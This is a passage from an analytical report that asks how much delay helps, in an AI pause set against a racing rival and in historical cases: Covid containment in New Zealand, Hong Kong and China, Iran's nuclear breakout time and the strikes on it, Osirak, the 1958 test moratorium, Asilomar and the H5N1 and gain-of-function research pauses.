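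Restricting copying may allow a longer pause than restricting hardware, according to Gan's model. Of the two hardware measures, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the leader's longest possible pause from 12 to 13.4 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Halving the rate of copying lengthens it to 15.2 months. Ways to reduce copying include better security at American companies and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. If the US used the extra time for a longer pause with safety research, the global risk would fall from 29% to 24% with either hardware measure and to 18% with copying halved. If American companies kept racing, the longer lead would not delay the danger.

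## What did buying time achieve in pandemics?

During the Covid-19 pandemic, several governments held the virus back for a year or two but could not get rid of it. New Zealand vaccinated most of its people in that time, and fewer of them died over the whole pandemic than expected from earlier trends. Hong Kong also gained two years, but only 18% of its residents aged 80 and over had received two vaccine doses shortly before the virus finally spread. More than 4,000 people in that age group died within eleven weeks.

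### Why postponing infections can save lives

Slower spread can reduce deaths even if just as many people eventually catch the virus, because hospitals do not fill up all at once. In Hong Kong, the share of known cases that ended in death tripled during the worst weeks of early 2022. *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths* (Xin, Law and colleagues, 2025) gives extreme pressure on hospitals as the likely reason. People who fall ill later may also get better treatment, such as the antiviral drug Paxlovid. The benefit is largest if people can be vaccinated before they are infected.

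A simple model shows how much depends on the vaccine. Suppose a government can prevent almost all infections for up to T months, after which it lifts every restriction and the virus spreads as it would have at the start. A vaccine arrives at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per month. If it arrives in time, a share u of people take it and become immune. The delay then avoids this share of infections:

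u × (1 − e^(−λT)).

| Situation | 6-month delay | 18-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine takes a year on average, everyone accepts it | 39% | 78% |
| The same, but half of people refuse it | 20% | 39% |
| Vaccine takes four years on average, everyone accepts it | 12% | 31% |
| No vaccine ever comes | 0% | 0% |

The one-year average is close to what happened, since mass vaccination began in December 2020, about a year after the outbreak in Wuhan.

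Restrictions can end early if the vaccine arrives. If the wait for a vaccine averages one year, restrictions last an average of 4.7 months under the 6-month limit and 9.3 months under the 18-month limit. The longer limit imposes about twice the burden and avoids about twice as many infections. Because the arrival rate is constant, the chance of getting a vaccine in the next month is 8% at the start and still 8% after 18 months without one. If waiting was worthwhile at the start, it still is, unless trials have failed, people have turned against the vaccine or the restrictions have become harder to bear.

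Restrictions can prevent some infections even without a vaccine, if they slow the virus instead of stopping it. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*, estimated that each infected person initially passed the virus to 2.57 others. By the standard epidemic formula, an uncontrolled wave would then infect about 90% of people, although immunity in 61% would be enough to stop further spread, if immunity lasted. Well-timed restrictions can prevent some of the infections between those two levels, but restrictions that stop the virus completely and then end all at once prevent none of them.

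Economists who calculated the best policy disagree about how long to keep restrictions while waiting for a vaccine. *Economics and Epidemics* (2026), which starts from the situation in July 2020, finds that a vaccine one year away justifies strict limits for the first few months and only modest loosening until it arrives. If the vaccine takes more than four years, the best policy is almost no restrictions. In *A Macroeconomic SIR Model for COVID-19* (2020), the high-risk group should spend less than seven months in lockdown, even though a vaccine is expected after eighteen months. *Optimal Epidemic Control in Equilibrium with Imperfect Testing and Enforcement* (2021) finds that the extra benefit of a lockdown over people's own caution shrinks as the expected wait for a vaccine grows to about a year, but increases again for longer waits.

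### Travel restrictions bought days or weeks

China closed Wuhan's airport and cut the city off on 23 January 2020. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated the effect with a computer model that divided the world into more than 3,200 areas around major transport hubs and simulated infected people travelling between them, based on flight and local travel data. They fitted the model to the cases other countries had detected in travellers.

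The Wuhan travel ban delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days. About 7,500 people outside Wuhan were already infected the day before the ban began, according to the model's central estimate. The ban at first reduced the cases other countries imported from China by 77%, but imports rose again within a few weeks as the virus spread in other Chinese cities.

Even a 90% cut in travel to and from mainland China would have delayed the epidemic there by no more than two weeks if people kept infecting each other at the same rate. Combining travel limits with a 25% reduction in transmission would have moved the peak from around the start of May to late June.

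Travel limits alone delay an outbreak only briefly because infections grow exponentially. Infections doubled about every 4.2 days. If a country blocks 90% of incoming cases, it starts with a tenth as many, but the outbreak makes up that difference in 3.3 doublings, or 14 days. Blocking 99% delays it by 28 days. If other measures double the doubling time, each travel restriction delays the outbreak twice as long. The same arithmetic limits the delay from a compute cap when algorithms keep improving.

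Earlier evidence on influenza is similar. *Lessons from past pandemics* describes a model of the 2009 flu pandemic in Hong Kong, in which cutting air travel from infected regions by 99% delayed the peak by up to two weeks. Cutting land travel from China as well extended the delay to about three and a half weeks. Neither measure reduced the size of the epidemic by more than 10%.

### New Zealand and Australia

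New Zealand closed its border, made quarantine compulsory for arrivals and imposed strict lockdowns, which kept the virus from spreading in the community for most of the period from June 2020 to August 2021. The more transmissible Delta variant then ended the country's attempt to eliminate the virus, but by the end of 2021 more than 80% of New Zealanders had received two vaccine doses. According to The Spinoff's *Covid-19 Royal Commission releases first report* (2024), the official inquiry credited vaccination with saving an estimated 6,500 lives.

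Researchers usually compare countries by excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected without the pandemic. Differences in how doctors record Covid-19 as a cause of death don't affect this measure. In *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) calculated excess deaths for 34 countries, extending the trends from 2015 to 2019 to estimate expected deaths. Some of their results, per 100,000 people, are below.

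| Country | 2020–22 | 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | −21 | −35 |
| Denmark | 26 | −21 |
| Australia | 81 | 158 |
| Norway | 82 | 152 |
| Sweden | 131 | 169 |
| Finland | 167 | 259 |
| England and Wales | 268 | 366 |
| United States | 405 | 431 |

New Zealand would have had about 14,000 more deaths by the end of 2022 if its five million people had died at the same excess rate as people in England and Wales. In *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, Madden (2026) adjusted the figures for 32 countries to a common age structure and found that New Zealand had the lowest excess mortality. The adjustment hardly changed the countries' ranking, so age differences do not explain the pattern.

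Because of the delay, most people in New Zealand were vaccinated before they were exposed to the virus. Covid-19 still caused or contributed to about 5,500 deaths there, according to *Whītiki Aotearoa*, the second report of the official inquiry (NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, 2026).

Australia's record is less clear. It also held infections down in the first two years, and its excess mortality to the end of 2022 was well below Sweden's. But over the five years to 2024, the gap shrank from 50 deaths per 100,000 to 11. The baseline may be part of the reason. Australian death rates were falling by about 2% a year before the pandemic, and Chen and colleagues count deaths above that falling trend as excess.

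### Hong Kong and mainland China

Hong Kong recorded only 213 Covid-19 deaths before the Omicron variant reached it in January 2022. By then it had offered two vaccines for most of a year, but coverage was lowest among the people most likely to die. Smith, Hakim and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage*, give these figures for 23 December 2021:

| Age | Two doses or more |
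|---|---|
| 30–59 | 80% |
| 60–69 | 63% |
| 70–79 | 45% |
| 80 and over | 18% |

Overall, 64% of eligible people had received two doses, but people aged 60 and over, who made up 28% of those eligible, accounted for 96% of the deaths that followed. Suppose a vaccine prevents every death among those who take it. Vaccinating 90% of younger people and 30% of older people would give overall coverage of 73% but prevent only 32% of deaths. Vaccinating 30% of younger people and 90% of older people instead would lower coverage to 47% but prevent 88% of deaths.

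New Zealand had vaccinated 95% of people aged 60 and over, compared with 49% in Hong Kong. Infections rose similarly in both places after Omicron arrived, but deaths peaked at 2.1 per million people a day in New Zealand and 38 in Hong Kong. Smith and colleagues report that unvaccinated people over 60 in Hong Kong died at 21 times the rate of those with at least two doses. That ratio probably exaggerates the protection, because Smith and colleagues seem to have used the sizes of the two groups late in the wave, after many old people had rushed to get vaccinated. Using the December group sizes instead gives a ratio of about six.

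Waiting had done little to make the virus itself less dangerous. *Epidemiology of Infections with SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2 Variant, Hong Kong, January–March 2022* found roughly the same risk of death among unvaccinated patients as in earlier waves. Xin and colleagues estimate that Hong Kong had about 13,500 more deaths than expected in 2022, an excess of 27%. That is 184 excess deaths per 100,000 people in one year, nearly as many as the 201 that Chen and colleagues find for France over three years.

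Mainland China held out even longer and then lifted almost all its restrictions at once on 7 December 2022. About 90% of people caught the virus, most of them within a few weeks. The government had vaccinated a billion people by September 2021, so many of those doses had been given more than a year before the wave began, and the protection from vaccines fades. The Chinese vaccines were also weaker than foreign mRNA vaccines, which China authorised only for foreigners living there. Before Omicron, two doses of CoronaVac, one of the main Chinese vaccines, reduced the risk of death by 55% among people aged 80 and over. Vaccines of this kind worked less well against Omicron.

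Nobody knows how many people died. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that estimated the number without access to national death records. The last estimate below comes from an epidemic model in *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

| Evidence | Deaths |
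|---|---|
| Official count of Covid-19 deaths in hospital | about 81,000 |
| Online searches about mourning and funerals | 0.71 million excess |
| Obituaries, for city residents only | 0.92 million excess |
| National survey about deaths in the family | 1.35 million excess |
| Online searches and university obituaries, people aged 30 and over | 1.87 million excess |
| Model of the epidemic | 1.41 million from Covid-19 |

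Much of the disagreement is about how many people would have died anyway. The lowest excess estimate assumes 2.2 million normal deaths over three months, and the highest assumes 1.3 million over two months among people aged 30 and over. Fung and colleagues rate all four estimates at high risk of bias. The most reliable studies they found used official registers but covered only a town and a district in Shanghai, where deaths were about two and a half times the expected number.

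China's long delay may still have saved lives overall. In a population of 1.4 billion, the estimates of excess deaths come to between 50 and 130 per 100,000 people, far below the American figure. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the study behind the lowest estimate, also found 1.48 million fewer deaths than expected while the restrictions were in force. Subtracting the excess deaths in the later wave leaves a net 767,000 lives saved. This result assumes that online searches about funerals track deaths equally well before, during and after the restrictions, which is hard to check.

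The size of the wave was foreseeable. In May 2022, seven months before the restrictions ended, Cai and colleagues published a forecast of 1.55 million deaths within six months if China let Omicron spread, along with advice on opening up in stages.

### What the waiting cost

Some people died because of the measures against the virus, or because they were afraid to go to hospital. Hong Kong had an estimated 1,800 excess deaths from other diseases in 2020, ten times its Covid-19 deaths that year. Xin and colleagues suggest that delayed or reduced medical care may explain them. New Zealand followed a similar strategy and had fewer deaths than expected in 2020, so this harm is not inevitable.

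Buying time also caused other harms in New Zealand. Hospitals postponed planned operations, fewer people had cancer screening and fewer children received routine vaccinations. The quarantine system handled about 230,000 arrivals but had too few places, and its booking system left some citizens stranded abroad while relatives were dying at home. School attendance and achievement fell, especially among Māori and Pacific students and in Auckland.

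The government also set up a recovery fund of NZ$60 billion, about NZ$12,000 a person. If the delay saved 14,000 lives, as the comparison with England and Wales suggests, the whole fund cost about NZ$4 million per life saved. That is well below the US$10 million at which Jones values an American life. England also spent heavily, so much of this money was not an extra cost of holding the virus back. The New Zealand Government's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026) stresses the inquiry's finding that more than half of the fund was spent on things with no direct connection to the pandemic.

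In the same statement, the government blames its predecessor for keeping restrictions longer than necessary, against public health advice. The inquiry's own summary of the late-2021 lockdowns is less critical, as Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues show in *Covid-19 Inquiry*. It describes the decisions as reasonable and says they "closely followed the public health advice", though a more structured review could have led to a change of strategy sooner. The inquiry's first report had already found the length of Auckland's lockdown justified because it gave Māori and Pacific communities more time to get vaccinated. It also noted that two Australian states had ended their lockdowns at lower vaccination levels without a resulting rise in cases.

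### How much did the lockdowns themselves achieve?

Comparisons across countries can't easily separate the effect of lockdowns from geography, wealth and people's own caution. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* compares 193 jurisdictions in 2020 and 2021. Those with an explicit policy of keeping the virus out or eliminating it had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected, while the others had 166.5 more. But only five jurisdictions had such a policy, and islands in general, whose borders are much easier to close, had 65 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 194 elsewhere.

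Sweden is the usual counterexample because it imposed fewer restrictions than its neighbours. *The aftermath of COVID-19* finds similar excess mortality in Sweden, Norway and Denmark over 2020–22, and twice as much in Finland. But Chen and colleagues put Sweden's figure for the same years at five times Denmark's. The estimates differ largely because *The aftermath of COVID-19* bases expected deaths on the level of mortality in 2015–19, while Chen and colleagues project the trend forward.

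The timing of the deaths is less controversial. Sweden's excess deaths came mostly in 2020 and its neighbours' mostly in 2022. *Cause-specific excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway, and Sweden* suggests this difference may reflect their different policies. Even if the totals were equal, delay alone would have given many of the people who eventually died in the neighbouring countries about two more years of life. New Zealand gained much more, since many of the people it protected did not die of the virus later.

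Orders to stay at home may still have had an effect in Sweden's neighbours. Swedes changed their behaviour without such orders, so the comparison measures only what stricter rules added. It provides little evidence of what would have happened if nobody had reduced contact with others.

### Why some places used the time better

New Zealand could reasonably expect a vaccine. Its buyers assumed that only one candidate in five would work, so they ordered from several developers. If candidates succeed or fail independently, ordering five instead of one raises the chance that at least one works from 20% to 67%. Hong Kong already had working vaccines but had made little progress in getting them to old people.

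Hong Kong's low vaccination rate among older people was a problem of urgency more than capacity. Two-dose coverage among people aged 80 and over rose from 18% in late December 2021 to 39% by 21 March 2022, when the city was targeting them mid-outbreak. If someone had been responsible for reaching that level a year earlier, many more people would have had some protection before the wave. *Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves* suggests that vaccination may have seemed less pressing because Hong Kong had stopped earlier outbreaks and intended to keep doing so regardless of vaccination. Singapore treated containment as temporary until it had vaccinated vulnerable people, and its Omicron death rate was much lower than Hong Kong's.

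New Zealand also wasted some of its time. The inquiry found that the government did not make the best use of the quiet period before Delta and had no "plan B" if elimination failed. Chris Hipkins, the minister responsible, admitted that everyone had been focused on "right now" and that a separate group should have planned the next steps. Māori and Pacific health providers wanted drive-through and pop-up clinics early, but officials concentrated on fixed vaccination sites. The inquiry concluded that a faster rollout in those communities would have saved lives and probably shortened Auckland's last lockdown.

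An elimination policy is hard to end because its success makes any new infection look like failure. New Zealand's leaders were reluctant to announce the end of theirs because they expected a public backlash once people began to fall ill. The inquiry therefore recommends that governments describe such a policy as temporary from the start. It also recommends a trigger outside the government's control to force regular reviews, such as a legal duty to report to Parliament or an independent board. In July 2026 the government accepted all 63 of the inquiry's recommendations in some form, but only 21 in full. It rejected a separate pandemic law in favour of a review of existing health legislation.

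### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Doctors can measure how well a vaccine works before a country relies on it, by giving it to some volunteers and a placebo to others, then counting how many in each group fall ill. A government can then set a clear condition for ending restrictions, such as New Zealand's early aim of vaccinating 90% of every population group. AI developers can test for some kinds of bad behaviour, but no trial measures how much a safety method lowers the chance of a catastrophe from a model that does not exist yet. A pause that lasts until AI is safe therefore has no comparable condition for ending.

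Vaccination can also work despite some failures. A vaccine that fails in one person in ten still prevents most deaths, and New Zealand could learn from countries that started vaccinating earlier. If a failure in a single powerful AI system could kill everyone, no country could learn from another's mistake.

A country can hold back a virus for its own people even if the rest of the world does not. New Zealand's border protected New Zealanders while the virus spread almost everywhere else. A country that pauses AI alone is still exposed to whatever its rivals build.

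Finally, lockdowns did not stop vaccine laboratories from working, whereas a badly designed AI pause can slow down safety research too.

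## What did buying time achieve in arms control and research moratoria?

The 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran about a year away from enriching enough uranium for a bomb, but its limits held for only three and a half of the ten years planned. US intelligence agencies estimated that the air strikes of June 2025 added roughly six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. Inspectors have not seen Iran's highly enriched uranium since the strikes. Pauses in scientific research have usually ended with new rules, and genetic engineering is the main case in which researchers also learned how to make the work safer.

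### What breakout time measures

Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, counting from the day it decides to try. The country may never make that decision, so a breakout time of one week does not mean that a bomb is one week away.

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning uranium gas at high speed, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. That share is 0.7% in natural uranium, below 5% in most reactor fuel and about 90% in weapons. By the standard formula for enrichment, a country that has enriched uranium to 3.67% has done about 73% of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium, and one that has reached 60% has done about 99%. Breakout time therefore depends on the stockpile as much as on the number of centrifuges.

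The next table gives US officials' estimates for Iran, from two Congressional Research Service reports, *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) and *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

| Date | Situation | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Before the deal | 2 to 3 months |
| From January 2016 | Iran keeps to the deal | At least a year |
| March 2022 | The US has left and Iran exceeds the limits | As little as a week |
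| May 2025 | Shortly before the strikes | "Probably less than one week" |

A country also has to turn the uranium into metal and build a device that can detonate it. When negotiators concluded the deal, US intelligence agencies thought these steps would take Iran about a year, and that Iran could do them while enriching the uranium. The total time to build a bomb was therefore the longer of the two, about a year both before the deal and under it. The deal lengthened only the enrichment, which inspectors could watch.

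That was still useful because it gave other countries more warning. Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official under President Obama, wrote that the one-year breakout time was meant to leave enough time for an international response. If outsiders had needed a month to notice that Iran had started, they would have had one or two months to respond in 2013, eleven under the deal and none by March 2022.

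These estimates assume that Iran would use the plants it had declared to inspectors. The US government long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, so the Congressional Research Service warns that breakout time does not accurately measure Iran's ability to build a bomb. Negotiators used it because it was public, easy to calculate and easy to explain to voters.

### How long the 2015 deal held

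Under the deal, Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%, roughly a quarter of what it would need for one bomb. It sent 97% of its enriched uranium to Russia and accepted inspections that went far beyond the usual ones (Bunn 2026, *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*).

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the US was leaving the deal. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, but starting in July 2019, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found that it was exceeding them. By mid-2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

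Some of the lost breakout time could not be recovered. State Department officials thought breakout time would have stayed below a year even if Iran had returned to the deal, because its engineers had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. Iran could have shipped the uranium abroad again, but its engineers would have kept that experience.

It is hard to say whether the nuclear deal with Iran delayed a bomb, because Iran might not have built one in those years anyway. US intelligence agencies believe that Iran stopped its weapons programme in 2003, and in 2025 they still reported that it was not building a bomb. It is more certain that the deal gave other governments longer warning of any attempt to build one, but they did not use this to agree on anything more lasting before the deal broke down.

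### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the US joined on 21 June by attacking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Officials soon disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. Most of the early estimates below come from *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025), and the CIA director's comes from Al-Monitor (2025).

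| Who | What they estimated | Time |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | Setback to the programme | "Maybe a few months" |
| Head of the IAEA | Time until Iran could enrich uranium again | "Matter of months" |
| Pentagon | Setback to the programme | One to two years |
| Director of the CIA | Time to overcome the damage | "Years" |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Setback to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons | "Many years" |

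Some of these figures are compatible because they measure different things. Iran could need years to rebuild three large sites and still be able to enrich uranium in a smaller plant within months. The time to a bomb depends on the fastest remaining route, so destroying a plant delays a bomb only by the time Iran needs to replace the plant or find another route.

Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that the location of the enriched uranium hardly mattered, because the strikes had destroyed the plant that turned uranium gas into metal. Iran cannot build a bomb without such a plant. But the value of destroying it depends on how quickly Iran could build another, perhaps in secret, and the public estimates do not include that figure.

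A later and more precise estimate appears in the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters report from May 2026. According to its unnamed sources, US intelligence agencies thought before the strikes that Iran could make the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards that it would take nine months to a year. The difference is about six months, but could be anywhere from three to nine given the two ranges.

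That is much less than governments first claimed. In *Iran nuclear programme ‘set back’ but not wiped out*, by Touitou, Riondet and Dunlop, a European diplomat recalled first hearing that the delay was several years, and later that it was only several months. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* recommends taking the longer Israeli estimate seriously because Israel has thoroughly penetrated Iran's military and political institutions. But Israel and the Pentagon were judging their own attacks, which is a reason to give more weight to the intelligence agencies' later figure.

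### The war that began in February 2026

The US and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader. In early May, after two months of war, the US estimate was still nine months to a year. The attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, and few nuclear targets remained that bombs could easily destroy. Eric Brewer, who used to lead US intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, pointed out that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

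Others think the war achieved more. An Israeli diplomat told Touitou and colleagues that Iran was no longer a "threshold" state, meaning one that could build a bomb at short notice, because Israel had killed scientists and hit universities that stored their data. In the same report, Spencer Faragasso of the Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank, called the setback substantial but said it was not permanent "by any means". His colleague David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, argues that killing scientists destroys practical skill even if the knowledge survives. That could make a first Iranian bomb less likely to work, which an estimate of the delay in months does not capture.

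The length of the delay depends mostly on the uranium itself. According to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), the Institute for Science and International Security thinks 265 to 287 kg may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kg at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. Most of it is gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. US intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

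Inspectors cannot check the bombed sites because Iran has kept them out since June 2025, and in the quarter before the IAEA's November 2026 board meeting they inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). They have also never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first strikes. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location and is increasingly worried about it.

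Losing the inspectors can cancel the time that the strikes gained. If building a bomb takes six months longer but outsiders also notice the attempt six months later, they have no more time to respond than before. The 2015 deal lengthened the time needed to build a bomb and made progress easier to monitor. The strikes also lengthened that time, but they made monitoring harder. Intelligence services may still notice an attempt without inspectors.

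The attacks may also have made Iran more likely to try to build a bomb. Bunn expects the war to leave a weaker government more determined to build one, and Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) raises the same possibility. In November, Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to the supreme leader, said Iran might enrich uranium to 90% for propulsion systems. But this was not an official decision, and Stephen, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?*, found no verified evidence of a move towards a bomb.

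So far, the time gained has not produced a settlement. Both rounds of strikes interrupted negotiations. In 2025 the two sides were about to meet for a sixth time, and in 2026 talks were still under way, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* indicates. Iran and the US signed a preliminary deal to end the war in June 2026 but left the nuclear terms for later. Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reported the IAEA's view that Iran's promise not to build a bomb would need thorough checks. By September the war was in its seventh month. In November Iran announced that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war ended for good.

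### Did the Osirak raid speed Iraq up?

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. For many years people cited the raid as proof that force can buy time. Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it fought the US and its allies in 1991, and supporters of the raid argue that it might have had one if the reactor had survived.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid had two opposite effects. Iraq could no longer hope to get plutonium from the reactor and had to enrich uranium instead, which was slower and more difficult. But the raid also triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed before. A decade later, despite the programme's great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

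According to USC Dornsife, Braut-Hegghammer interviewed several scientists from Iraq's programme and called the effort before the raid "both directionless and disorganized". France had promised to shut the reactor down if it detected any attempt to use it for weapons. According to a Belfer Center policy brief, Iraq wanted the reactor for training and experience that it could use later if it acquired a larger reactor without safeguards. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, also doubts that the raid caused much delay, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

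The disagreement is mainly about what Iraq would have done without the raid. Suppose, using invented figures, that without the raid there was a 20% chance Iraq would have tried to build a bomb, which would have taken eight years. The raid raised that chance to 80% but lengthened the work to twelve years. Between the eighth year and the twelfth, the raid makes the world safer. After the twelfth year, an Iraqi bomb is four times as likely as it would have been without the raid.

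The Gulf War came in the tenth year after Israel's raid, and UN inspectors then dismantled the Iraqi programme. Anyone who judges the raid by the absence of an Iraqi bomb in 1991 credits it with an outcome that the later war made permanent. Israel could not have counted on Iraq invading Kuwait.

The attack on Osirak is a weak guide to Iran in some respects. Iraq had hardly begun working towards a bomb in 1981, while Iran had spent decades on enrichment and already had material for several bombs. An attack could not turn Iran's effort from disorganised to serious, because it already was serious. But an attack could still change what Iran's leaders want to do with their programme, and Braut-Hegghammer's findings make that risk more credible.

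After some raids, no programme seems to have restarted. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007, and inspectors have found no sign that Syria built another. Civil war broke out there less than four years later, so it is again hard to say what the raid achieved by itself.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The US, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, without a treaty requiring it, while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. The pause lasted 34 months, from the last Soviet test on 3 November 1958 to the next one on 1 September 1961. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

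The Soviet Union ended the moratorium with 59 tests in about two months, including a blast of about 50 megatons, the largest nuclear explosion in history. Such a large series must have taken months to prepare, so part of the work had continued during the moratorium. The US resumed testing within two weeks, and 1962 had more tests than any other year, with 178 worldwide.

The rebound made up for a little over half of the lost testing. The three powers had carried out about 85 tests a year in 1957 and 1958, and at that rate the pause prevented about 240. In the sixteen months after it ended, they carried out about 130 more than the old rate would have produced. This estimate is rough, partly because all three had hurried to test before the 1958 deadline.

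Researchers did learn something useful, mostly about how to verify a test ban. In August 1958, experts from both sides had concluded that about 180 monitoring stations could detect underground explosions down to five kilotons. Data from American tests that autumn showed that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter also calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity. The US responded with a large seismology research programme.

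This knowledge shaped the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. It sharply reduced radioactive fallout, but the arms race continued, and more than two thirds of all nuclear tests took place after the treaty.

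The moratorium collapsed, but it contributed to an agreement two years later. Without it and the Geneva talks, the negotiators would have had a less clear idea of which kinds of test they could verify. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both governments, and growing public anger about fallout also helped bring about the agreement.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and about inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer. Scientists seem to have complied almost everywhere, although nobody could force them to.

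The pause was meant to be temporary, giving its organisers time to hold a conference on the risks, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. About 140 people, most of them biologists, agreed that most of the work could restart under safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous, but they kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. The general pause had lasted about seven months, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

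At first the rules rested on very little evidence. Nobody knew how likely altered bacteria were to escape, survive and harm people, so the participants at Asilomar mostly had to guess. Their most original idea was biological containment, or using organisms that cannot live outside the laboratory. A team led by Roy Curtiss then spent more than a year developing a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that depended on special nutrients, and the NIH approved it in 1976.

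Direct evidence on the danger came later. In an experiment for the NIH, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH had already begun to relax its guidelines and kept relaxing them over the following years. American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria in 1982.

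Most of the growth in safety knowledge therefore came after the pause, under the rules. Seven months was too short for the important experiments but long enough to agree on conditions under which they could go ahead. The rules also gave laboratories a reason to develop safer strains.

Critics saw the whole episode as unnecessary. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it. The experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than feared, so the pause may have prevented no harm. It was still a reasonable precaution in 1974, because seven months was a short delay and nobody could rule out a disaster.

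The biologists also had advantages that AI developers lack. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders could meet in one hall. Commercial competition had hardly begun, as Genentech, the first company to build its business on the technique, was not founded until 1976.

### Two pauses on dangerous viruses

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the US made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers agreed to pause this work for 60 days.

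The pause lasted a year instead. During that time, officials and scientists argued mainly about whether to publish the two studies. A US advisory board first recommended withholding the details, then changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared by the end of June. The US government also introduced a policy on research that people could misuse. In February 2013, a month after the researchers announced the end of their pause, it added a separate review for funding H5N1 experiments of this kind.

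The delay applied only to follow-up work, since the two teams had already made their viruses. It led to new rules on funding and laboratory safety, but hardly any new measurements of how often viruses escape from laboratories. Nobody set out to measure escape rates during the original 60 days or the ten months that followed.

A second, more ambitious pause began in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at US government laboratories. The White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research. The pause lasted 38 months and at first affected 21 projects, although the NIH later exempted ten of them.

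This time the government did commission research on the risks. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a report of about 1,000 pages comparing the dangers and benefits of different experiments. Gryphon found that good data on human error in biological laboratories barely existed, so it had to borrow figures from other industries. The report helped officials decide which experiments deserved the most attention, but they could not use it to determine how likely an accident was. Finding out would have required laboratories to record and share their mistakes for years.

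The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department introduced a special review for research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Few projects went through it. After the Covid-19 pandemic, critics argued that the review covered too little, and in 2024 the White House announced a broader policy, due to take effect in May 2025.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to start, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement. They missed the early September deadline. More than a decade after the first funding pause, the US was again pausing research while it wrote rules, and it still didn't have the data on laboratory accidents that Gryphon had lacked.

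### What the cases share

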